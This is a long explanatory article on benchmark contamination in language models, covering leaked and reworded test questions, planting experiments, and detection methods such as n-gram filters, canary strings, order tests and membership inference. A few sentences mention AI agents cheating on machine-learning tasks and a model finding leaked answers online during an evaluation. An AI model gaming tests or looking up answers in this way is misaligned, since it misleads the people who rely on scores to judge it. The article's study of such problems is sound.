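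The test also contained flawed tasks, which made memorization more valuable. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 tasks that one of its earlier models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the automatic checks rejected correct repairs. Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole test, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, however, it estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken too.

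Keeping a test private reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't eliminate it. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. It also runs CursorBench, an internal test that Epoch AI describes as built from real sessions with Cursor's product. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor discloses that the training data accidentally included an old copy of the company's own code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. The code wasn't the test itself, but presumably some of the tasks involved it. An outsider would have had little chance of discovering this. Cursor couldn't tell how large the advantage was, so it left the score out, and it removed the code from the data for future models.

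### Quoted, reworded and rebuilt questions

Test questions also spread one at a time. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that medical exam questions appear on exam-preparation sites, forums and social media. A developer who removes the original file from the training data may still keep hundreds of pages that quote parts of it.

Test questions are harder to find in training data when they have been reworded. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for examples, however worded, that would teach a model enough to solve a particular test question. They found such examples for every task in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the tasks they took from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They also tried the filters that developers use,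 and the best one removed only 6.5% of the matches.

These percentages are less alarming than they sound. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training example is such a function. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a student who had done it in class wouldn't be accused of having seen the exam. A close match to a difficult contest problem is more worrying, because contestants are supposed to find the method themselves.

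Synthetic data, meaning text written by a model for training other models, can produce many such matches. A developer may take a set of good problems and have a model write many variations on each. If the original set includes test questions, or problems already adapted from a test, the new data will contain reworded test questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents cheat on machine learning tasks, cites earlier evidence of contamination through datasets derived from benchmarks. Olmo 3's pretraining data contains relatively little deliberately reworded text, so Spiesberger and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in other developers' undisclosed data.

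### Looking up the answers

A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test. This spoils the score even if the answers weren't in its training data, so using questions written after the training cutoff doesn't prevent the problem.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the agent came across a page with both the question and its answer. For MedXpertQA, a newer set, the share was under 1%. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of only 149 questions. The effect is modest partly because the agent could answer many of the leaked questions anyway.

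Anthropic found the same when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are meant to be hard to find online. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account that some of the answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of the same account, reports that 11 questions were affected, most of them by ordinary public leaks. When Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

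In both studies, the researchers could inspect what the agent had found, but outsiders have no such record of a model's training data. Developers sometimes publish their own estimates of contamination's effect, which differ widely. Meta calculated that contamination might have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on one test of common sense and 14 on another, while OpenAI concluded in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that contamination had very little effect overall. Nobody else can repeat either calculation without the training data, and methods that rely only on a model's behaviour are less certain.

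Developers also have a bad incentive to keep their training data secret, because publishing it risks the embarrassment of others finding test questions in it. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they could find the copies only because its developers had been so open.

### Planting test questions on purpose

To measure how much contamination raises scores, researchers plant test questions in a new model's training text. They then compare the model's score on those questions with its score on similar ones they left out.

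Jiang and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that planted questions could indeed raise scores. According to Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, Jiang's team distinguished between leaking only the text of a question and leaking the answer with it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, varied the size of the model, the amount of training text and the number of copies. They used a mixture of seven multiple-choice tests and scattered the questions, with their correct answers, at random through the text. These are the scores of models trained on the compute-optimal amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter:

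| Parameters | Questions left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

On questions that weren't in its training text, the largest model scored 10 points higher than the smallest. Adding four copies of a question to the training text had a larger effect, raising the largest model's score by over 15 points. The copies were a tiny part of that text. For the model with 774 million parameters, one copy each of 10,000 questions made up about 0.003% of the total.

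But models forget test questions as they train on more text. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in the training of their smallest model and then continued with new text. After another 12.5 billion tokens, or about 100 per parameter, even questions planted 144 times gave the model no measurable advantage. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the model kept part of its advantage, so it needed new text to forget the questions completely.

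OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, showed similar forgetting. Adding four copies each of four tests to its training data raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of its remaining training, it had lost 87% of that gain.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the planting experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the compute-optimal amount. Four copies of the test questions raised its score by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. In the table above, a model of nearly the same size gained 15 and 43 points from the same numbers of copies, so longer training removed most of the effect of four copies but left much of the effect of 144.

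A few stray copies of a test question may do little for small models trained on trillions of tokens, but they could still raise the scores of large ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than any model in these experiments, but the 405-billion-parameter version was trained on only 39, about twice the compute-optimal amount. At that ratio, 12 copies raised the score of Bordt's smallest model by 18 points. Nobody has run the experiment on a model as large as the bigger Llama 3, and the same ratio may not have the same effect at that size.

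The gain also depends on when the copies appear in training. Bordt and colleagues saw the largest gains when the copies were spread evenly through training, as copies of a question that appears on many websites probably are. Anything in the post-training data comes near the end, so little new text follows to make the model forget it.

### When the model has to write out a solution

In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to rank the right option above a few wrong ones. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require full solutions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the problems and their worked answers.

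With ten copies or fewer, the models still solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text, more than any web crawl would contain by chance.

When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to practically zero, however many copies the models had seen, so the models had learned no mathematics from them. Their memory of the solutions was also fragile. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, and raising it to a common setting cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by up to a factor of 40. A single wrong word could stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution, and longer solutions gave more chances for such an error.

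Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their uncontaminated models and estimated E, the loss on the test that would remain even with unlimited computing power. Adding just one copy of the test to the training data brought the loss of almost all the models below E. So a model can become much better at predicting the text of a test without answering any more of its questions correctly.

### From memory to practice

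These small models could only memorise leaked questions. A more capable model can also learn from them how to answer similar ones, which makes contamination harder to distinguish from practice.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by training Olmo 3 further on half the questions from each of three tests. They used either exact copies or reworded versions of the questions, along with step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. One of the tests, MuSR, requires drawing conclusions from long stories such as murder mysteries. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on the questions used for training, on the other half of the same test, and on a different test of a related skill.

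| Training examples | Questions used | Other half of the test | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, reworded | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0 to +1.5 |
| MBPP, exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworded | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |

Training on exact copies of MBPP questions mostly helped with the copied questions, as one would expect from memorization. On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved just as much on questions it hadn't been trained on, so it must have learned something about that type of question. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization" because the improvement didn't extend to a different set of detective stories. That conclusion is uncertain because the model scored only slightly above chance on those stories before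 and after training, so they may have been too hard for it to show any progress.

Training on the reworded MBPP problems raised the score on a different programming test by almost 12 points. The model seems to have become better at programming, so this is hard to call cheating.

The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 post-training examples match any given MBPP question, and mixed reworded MuSR questions into ordinary training data at that rate. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained without the reworded questions. But MBPP consists of simple programming exercises, which are common online, while Olmo 3's post-training data contained no natural matches for MuSR. The result is therefore a fair estimate of the effect for tests that resemble common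 training material, but is probably too high for more unusual tests.

### Training on the test task

At the far end of this range, a model has seen none of the questions but has trained a lot on the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it wrong. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores.

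They compared 56 pretrained models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. To separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of its size and training, they fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is the model's accuracy and C is the amount of computing used to pretrain it. Below a threshold set by c, models only guess, scoring r. Above it, accuracy rises at rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same amount of computing.

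That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same extra questions, going through about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K three times. On both tests, the newer models' advantage shrank to half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

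Leaked answers could also explain the newer models' advantage, but another experiment makes this unlikely. The researchers gave the models two further tests, ARC and HellaSwag, in two formats. Newer models had no real advantage when each answer was scored by the probability the model assigned it as a continuation of the question, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions listed all the options as multiple choice. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats. The newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions, a skill a person learns in one lesson.

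The study covers pretrained models from several years ago, and its method requires access to a model's parameters or at least the ability to train it further. The method also doesn't help compare models with people, because students don't have time to work through 600,000 practice problems.

### Don't people practise on past papers too?

People prepare for exams by working through old ones, and we don't usually discount their results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare models that practise for a test to runners at the 1968 Mexico City Olympics who had an advantage because they had trained at high altitude. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. If practice is acceptable for runners and students, it seems unfair to hold it against a model.

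A model's test score can be compared with a student's when the questions are new to both. A student who has done twenty past papers still has to solve this year's problems, and so does a model that has trained on similar problems but not on the test itself. In both cases, a good score is evidence that the test taker can solve problems of that kind.

An examination board writes a new exam every year, so students who practise on old exams still face new questions. A benchmark often keeps the same questions for as long as people use it, so a model that has trained on them is like a student who saw the exam in advance. OpenAI uses this comparison to describe the problem with SWE-bench Verified.

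Even when the questions are new, the amount of practice affects what a score can predict. Universities use entrance exams because students who do well on them tend to do well in their courses, but those students have all had a roughly human amount of preparation. Nobody has checked whether high scores also predict later performance for someone who has worked through hundreds of thousands of similar problems.

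## How is contamination detected, with and without the training data?

A developer can check for contamination by searching the training data for the test's questions. People without access to that data have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour, for example by asking it to finish a question or by measuring how well it predicts the question's words. Some of these behavioural methods give strong evidence when they detect contamination, but none can show that the test was absent from the training data.

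### Searching the training data

The usual method is to check for n-gram overlap, meaning runs of n consecutive words or tokens that appear in both a test question and the training data. For GPT-3, OpenAI used runs of 13 and counted a question as contaminated if even one run matched, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023).

One famous puzzle has 23 words: "A bat and a ball cost £1.10 in total ..." The filter checks every run of 13 consecutive words, and the puzzle has 11 of these. If the training data contains the puzzle word for word, all 11 runs match. But every run includes the words "bat costs £1.00", so if a website retells the puzzle with "is" in place of "costs", none of the runs match and the filter misses it.

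A thorough rewrite is even harder to detect. *Assessing Contamination in Large Language Models* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) uses a version in which a scarf costs €210 more than a hat and the two together cost €220. It is solved the same way as the original puzzle, but the longest run of words they share is "how much does the".

Training on reworded test questions can raise a model's scores a lot. *CoreEval* (2025) cites earlier work in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased test questions performed about as well as GPT-4 on those tests. One way to detect such rewording, described in *Generalization or Memorization* (2024), is to have another language model judge whether a training text restates a test question. This catches more contamination than matching words does, but it takes far more computing.

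N-gram filters also raise false alarms. For example, a filter may flag the reading test SQuAD because the training data includes the test's Wikipedia passages, even if it doesn't include the questions. Filters can also miss contamination. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that a bug in OpenAI's filtering program let several tests into GPT-3's training data.

### Asking the model for the missing text

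Anyone who can use a model can give it the first part of a test question and ask for the rest. If it reproduces a long, unusual ending word for word, it has almost certainly seen the question. OpenAI used a more elaborate version of this approach on SWE-bench Verified.

Completion tests can mislead because some endings are easy to guess. If the tester shows 80% of the bat-and-ball puzzle, only "much does the ball cost" is left, and a person who had never seen the puzzle could probably supply it. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) measured this effect with 60 mathematics problems that the models could not have seen. When shown 80% of each problem, the models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly. The study recommends showing at most 60% of a question and leaving at least 15 words to complete. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, that means showing no more than eight words.

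Failure to complete a question is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the question. *How Much Is Left Matters* also tested models that developers had built by further training heavily flagged ones, and these could recall almost nothing. But a text that a model can no longer recite may still affect its predictions. In *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), a test based on how well models predict the next token worked about as well after post-training as before it for all but one model.

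In a masking test, the experimenter hides part of a multiple-choice question, usually one of the wrong answers, and asks the model to fill it in. The right answer follows from the facts, but a test writer can make up many different wrong ones, so reproducing the exact wording of a wrong answer suggests that the model memorized the question. This reasoning fails when the other options reveal the missing one. For example, some MMLU questions ask whether each of two statements is true and offer all four combinations of true and false, so a model can work out the hidden option from the other three.

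Masking also did poorly in a controlled comparison of contaminated and uncontaminated models. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that masking tests separated the two groups less well than every method it tried that was based on how improbable particular words were according to the model.

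### Putting a marker in the test file

Test makers can prepare for contamination by adding a canary string to their files, a line of unique text that usually includes a long random code. Developers can then remove every page that contains it from their training data. If they don't, an outsider can give the model the start of the code and ask for the rest. A code of 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has 16³² possible values, so a model is very unlikely to complete it by luck.

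A canary string only works if it stays with the questions, and someone who copies ten questions into a blog post will probably leave it out. Conversely, a model can learn the string from a web page that discusses it but contains none of the test. The string also doesn't stop anyone from training on the file. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, has a canary string in its files, but OpenAI later reported that parts of the collection had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and left BIG-bench out of the model's published results.

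*DyePack* describes a more elaborate marker. The test maker adds fake questions containing planted patterns and gives each pattern a randomly chosen answer. A model that has never trained on the file can match those answers only by chance. With eight patterns and ten possible answers to each, the probability of matching all eight is one in 100 million. The tester needs to see only the model's answers, and can calculate the risk of a false accusation in advance. But the method can't help with the many tests already online without such questions.

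### Testing the order of the questions

In most test files, the order of the questions is arbitrary. A model has no basis for assigning that order a higher probability than any other unless it was trained on the file, in which case it may have learned which question follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a statistical test. The test requires the probabilities that the model assigns to text, but not the training data or the model's parameters.

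The tester joins the questions together in their published order and calculates how probable the model finds the whole text. She then shuffles the questions many times and repeats the calculation for each new order. With m shuffles, of which k are at least as probable as the published order, the result is

p = (1 + k) ÷ (1 + m).

If 4 of 999 shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, then

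p = (1 + 4) ÷ (1 + 999) = 0.005.

The published order is among the five most probable of 1,000. If the model had never seen the file, this would happen only 5 times in 1,000. So a small p is strong evidence that the file was in the training data with its questions in that order. (It does not mean that there is a 99.5% chance of contamination, which would also depend on how likely contamination was to begin with.)

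With 999 shuffles, p can't go below 0.001, and each shuffle takes computing time, so Oren and colleagues developed a faster version of the test. It divides the file into sections, usually 50, and shuffles the questions within each. For each section, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. If the model wasn't trained on the file, these differences should average about zero.

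To check the method, Oren's team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, including planted copies of ten test sets. The faster version of the method detected every set planted ten or more times, with p at or below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, but missed all three sets planted once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

Bordt's experiments showed that even four copies can raise scores considerably. His team scattered the questions at random through the training text, so an order test could not have found anything, even in the models that saw each question 144 times. The test also misses questions that a developer shuffled before training, and paraphrases that don't follow the benchmark's original order. A high p therefore doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated, and even when p is low, the test doesn't measure how many points the model gained.

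The test can also give a false alarm if the published order isn't arbitrary. A file might number its questions or keep near-duplicates together, and a model could assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files. As a check, they ran the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical articles and so should not assign the published order a higher probability.

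"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" reports little sign of contamination in four general-purpose models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. The clearest exception was Mistral on a set of science questions (p = 0.001). The paper treats even this result with caution, because running dozens of tests can produce an occasional small p-value by chance.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to benchmarks in many languages and reported contamination in every model it tested except one, using a strict threshold of 0.001. Some of these results may be false alarms. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each passage. If the published file keeps those questions together, a model might assign that order a higher probability only because it is more coherent.

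### Measuring how predictable a question is

The order test needs a whole file of questions, but a psychology questionnaire may have only seven, so Yax and colleagues designed LogProber to check one question at a time. It uses the log-probability of each token, which is zero if the model gives the token a probability of 1 and more negative the lower the probability. The running total of these values over the question forms a curve that can only fall or stay level.

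Suppose a question has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.2. Each token then lowers the total log probability by 1.6, so the curve falls steadily to −32. If the model has memorised the question and gives every token after the fourth a probability of 0.98, the curve falls to −6.4 over the first four tokens and then stays almost level, ending at −6.8.

LogProber fits a simple formula to this curve:

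f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx)).

Here x is the position in the question, A is the depth at which the curve levels off, and B is how quickly it gets there. A high B with a low A suggests that the model recognised the question early. A nearly straight line gives a low B and a high A.

Yax and colleagues tested LogProber on an early Llama model, using the seven puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which include the bat and ball, and seven similar puzzles written after the model was trained. The average log(B) was 3.38 for the old puzzles and 0.37 for the new ones. They then trained the model on the new puzzles, showing it each one 30 times with its answer, and LogProber detected the change.

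But LogProber failed when the researchers gave the model the questions and trained it to predict only the answers. The model learned the answers perfectly, while the questions remained as hard for it to predict as before. This is a serious weakness because developers often post-train models this way. Reinforcement learning raises further problems for detectors.

Other methods examine the model's answers instead. CDD, described in *Generalization or Memorization*, has the model answer a question many times and checks how much the answers vary. If they are nearly identical, the model may have memorised the answer, or it may be able to work it out. For example, most models will confidently answer 8 when asked what comes next in 17817817817817, although they have probably never seen that exact question.

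Yax and colleagues later replaced LogProber's curve-fitting with a simpler score and compared the new version with CDD. They planted some MMLU questions in a model's training data and left others out. LogProber classified over 98% of cases correctly, while CDD flagged the MMLU questions whether or not the researchers had planted them, because the model was good enough at MMLU to be confident about questions it hadn't been trained on. However, the planted questions appeared 100 times each, and LogProber hasn't been tested on reworded questions.

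### Why the early results looked so good

LogProber is an example of membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour alone whether a text was in its training data. The best-known method is Min-K%, which uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. With K set to 20, the score of a 100-token text is the average log-probability of its 20 least likely tokens. Almost any model can predict the common words in a sentence, but a model should predict an odd name or number better if it was trained on the text.

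*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% and a test set called WikiMIA. The test set took texts that models had seen from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and unseen texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. Min-K% and its successors seemed to separate the two groups well. The best published method identified 43.2% of the seen texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones.

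Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then got better results without using a language model. They wrote a program that looked for dates in each text and guessed "seen" if none was later than 2022. At the same rate of false alarms, it identified 52.3% of the seen texts. A program that learned which words were typical of each group identified 94.7%. The seen and unseen texts differed so much that a good score on WikiMIA was not evidence of what a model remembered.

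Choosing texts from closer dates didn't solve the problem. One test set compared scientific articles from February and March 2023, but the March articles were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which was released that month, or a marker from one conference's submission template. Das and colleagues beat the published methods on all eight test sets they examined.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that membership inference performed poorly. They suggest this is because models train on most texts only a few times among billions of others, so each text leaves little trace, and because unseen texts often share phrases with training texts, which makes the two hard to tell apart. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) also concludes that methods such as Min-K% had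 been distinguishing texts by time period rather than by whether the model had trained on them. Researchers still use WikiMIA, though. *Gap-K%* (2026) evaluates a new method on WikiMIA and on a second test set.

Even at the inflated detection rate of 43.2%, the method would not help much with a real test. If 50 of 1,000 questions were contaminated, it would find about 22 of them and wrongly flag about 48 of the 950 clean ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged questions would be clean.

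### How reliable are the methods now?

The organisers of the Poisoned Chalice, a 2026 competition, tried to remove such shortcuts. Contestants had to work out which files of computer code a model had seen in training, with full access to the model's internal calculations. The organisers trained a simple program to separate seen from unseen files by their words, and kept only the files it got wrong. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) gives the results as AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random seen file above a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

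The better of the two entries scored 0.773 on one model and 0.753 on another that contestants couldn't practise on. Min-K%, the other entry and the remaining methods scored between 0.56 and 0.62. The winning method gives extra weight to comments, long names and unusual formatting, and also examines the model's internal activity. Some of its success may come from differences in style between the seen and unseen files, which came from two separately compiled collections. The word filter would not necessarily remove differences in formatting.

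Membership inference works better when researchers combine weak evidence from many texts. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that it works on language models if the tester has many documents that were either all in the training data or all absent from it. A benchmark with thousands of questions might meet this condition.

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods that combine evidence in this way. They used 27 models whose training on particular datasets was known, including general-purpose, medical and Polish-language models.

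LLM Dataset Inference calculates several scores that estimate whether a text was in the training data. It does this for each suspect text and for a set of similar texts that the model has not seen, then tests whether the suspect texts as a group seem more familiar to the model. When no unseen set exists, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to write new endings for the suspect texts and uses those for comparison. CoDeC measures how well the model predicts a question, both alone and after another question from the same dataset. Adding the other question usually improves predictions on unfamiliar material, so if it often makes them worse, CoDeC treats this as a sign of contamination.

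By the study's own count, 199 of 335 verdicts were correct, or nearly 60%. Its detailed tables, which add up to 201, also show how often the models had not trained on the data in question, and so how many verdicts would have been correct if the answer had always been "not trained on it":

| Method | Verdicts | Correct | Correct if the answer were always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 144 | 105 | 96 |
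| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 47 | 25 | 28 |
| CoDeC | 144 | 71 | 96 |

Always answering "no" would have given 220 correct verdicts, more than the three methods achieved together, but it would never find any contamination. CoDeC can also return an uncertain verdict, which counts as incorrect here. LLM Dataset Inference found 23 of the 48 real cases but raised 14 false alarms.

Many of those false alarms came from poor comparison texts. The open model OLMo 2 had not trained on either part of MMLU or of the reading test DROP. When the researchers used one part of each test as the suspect set and the other as the unseen set, the method flagged all three sizes of the model, probably because the two parts differed in difficulty or style. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had too little text because benchmarks are small. The model trained on a benchmark wrote unconvincing endings, which a simple classifier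 could tell from the real ones. With far more text, the method's correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes two ways an audit can fail. If the comparison set is bad, the audit is invalid and its positive results can't be trusted. An audit with too little data is underpowered, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the benchmark is uncontaminated. Zarzecki and colleagues didn't study order tests or masking tests, so their results aren't evidence about either method.

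Test makers could easily fix the comparison problem by publishing a matched comparison set with every benchmark, as *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends. For example, they could write 2,000 questions, choose 1,000 at random for the test and keep the rest for comparison. The two sets would then differ only by chance, so if the test questions were much more familiar to a model, it must have been exposed to them (as long as the comparison set hadn't leaked too). None of the four well-known benchmarks checked in the study, including MMLU, has such a set. Even a fair comparison might miss contamination, because methods based on probabilities have performed close to chance when seen and unseen texts were properly matched.

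Another approach limits how many contaminated questions are mistakenly passed as clean. An auditor collects questions known to be in the training data, measures how familiar they look to the model, and passes a new question as clean only if it looks much less familiar than nearly all of them. Such methods are called conformal, and Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026) report in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* that recent ones provably limit false identifications. If the limit is 10% and the method passes 300 questions as clean, on average no more than 30 of them will be contaminated. The guarantee holds only if the known contaminated questions resemble the unknown ones, which might not be true if the model saw the known questions many times and the others only once, in a paraphrase.

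Liu and colleagues also point out that filtering a test separately for each model leaves each with a different set of questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. The same problem affects comparisons with people. If a filter removes the 200 easiest questions from a model's test, the human baseline has to be recalculated without them.

### An audit that asks whether models are smarter than people

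In March 2026, Reddy M and Karmakar combined several of these methods to examine whether language models appear to beat people only because they have seen the questions. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. A web search flagged 13.8% of the questions and masking tests flagged an average of 72.5%, though both figures need closer scrutiny.

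In one web search test, researchers entered the start of each question and examined the text of the top five results. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A match shows that the question is easy to find online, but not that a model trained on it. The rates for individual subjects are also very uncertain. The highest, 66.7% for philosophy, represents six of nine questions.

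The masking figure counts questions flagged by either of two tasks. In one, the model had to supply a missing wrong answer, with at least half the words overlapping with the original. In the other, it had to supply the longest significant word in the question. Reddy M and Karmakar put the chance of guessing that word at about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. That would be right for someone picking a word at random from a dictionary, but language models are built to predict words from context, so their odds should be better.

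In the scarf-and-hat puzzle, if the tester hides the word after "The scarf and the hat cost 220€ in", almost anyone will guess "total" from the context. A model would too, so the audit would count the question as memorised even if it were new. On average, the models got 47.4% of the missing words right, but nobody knows how many of these they could have guessed. They reproduced a wrong answer option exactly only 14.2% of the time. An exact match is stronger evidence of memorisation, although some MMLU options are easy to work out from the others.

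The audit needed a control, such as the same masking tasks applied to questions written after the models were trained. If the models had passed on 70% of new questions, a rate of 72.5% on MMLU would be almost no evidence of memorisation. *Uncovering the Tells* tested five leading models with a different method and did include control texts. None of the models showed more signs of familiarity with MMLU than with the controls. This test was exploratory, and some of the models may have seen the control texts in training, which would hide contamination. But its results don't support the claim that models have memorised nearly three-quarters of MMLU.

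DeepSeek-R1's results suggest a problem with the scoring. The model never reproduced a missing word or wrong answer exactly, but had the highest rate of partial matches (76.6%). Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had stored the general content of the questions without their wording. A simpler explanation is that it wrote long responses, which would often contain half the words of the missing option but never match it exactly. A scoring program that couldn't find the final answer in such responses would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the ordinary questions, where guessing gives 25%.

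The audit estimates that contamination raised scores by about 4 percentage points. It reaches this figure by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4:

0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04.

The 0.4 is an assumption about how much contamination helps. With 0.1 the gain would be 1 point, and with 1 it would be 10. The audit doesn't measure the gain, which would require comparing the models' scores on flagged and unflagged questions of similar difficulty.

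In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 MMLU questions in two ways. One version used different words, and the other also described key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases and to 54.5% on the indirect versions. Reddy M and Karmakar see this as evidence that the models relied on familiar wording.

GPT-4o's own score, however, rose from 58.8% on the original questions to 67.7% on the paraphrases it wrote. Losing familiar wording can't explain an improvement. GPT-4o may have made the questions clearer, given away some of the answers, or found its own phrasing easier to follow. The rise could also be partly luck, since a score on 100 questions can easily be off by 5 points. The paraphrases may not have been equally difficult for every model, so the other models' scores may have fallen for reasons other than lost memory.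 For example, a mistake in a paraphrase could make a question harder or change its answer.

The size of the drop is uncertain too. Accuracy on the indirect versions is 7 points lower than on the originals when averaged over the six models, but 11.5 points lower when averaged over the six subjects. The two averages should be almost the same, because they cover the same models and roughly equal numbers of questions from each subject. The audit's most striking result, a drop of 19.8 points in both law and ethics, comes from the subject figures.

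A better design would compare each public question with several new versions that need the same reasoning, and use private questions to check whether the new versions are harder. *CleanScore* (2026) describes such an audit. Comparing models with people would also require human participants. Reddy M and Karmakar tested none, so their audit doesn't show whether people would also have lost 7 points on the indirect questions.

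## Why is contamination harder to detect in models trained to reason?

Most methods of detecting contamination from a model's behaviour look for text that the model predicts unusually well. These methods suit pretraining, which trains the model only to predict text. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards the model for correct answers instead, and it can leave much less evidence of which problems the model was trained on.

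### What a model learns from a reward

Suppose a test problem whose answer is 7 gets into the reinforcement learning data. The model never sees a written solution. It writes, say, eight attempts, and a program checks whether each one ends in 7. If two do, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each attempt with that average:

correct attempt: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75  
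wrong attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

The usual version also rescales these numbers. Training then makes the words of the two correct attempts more likely and the words of the other six less likely. If all eight attempts fail, they score zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

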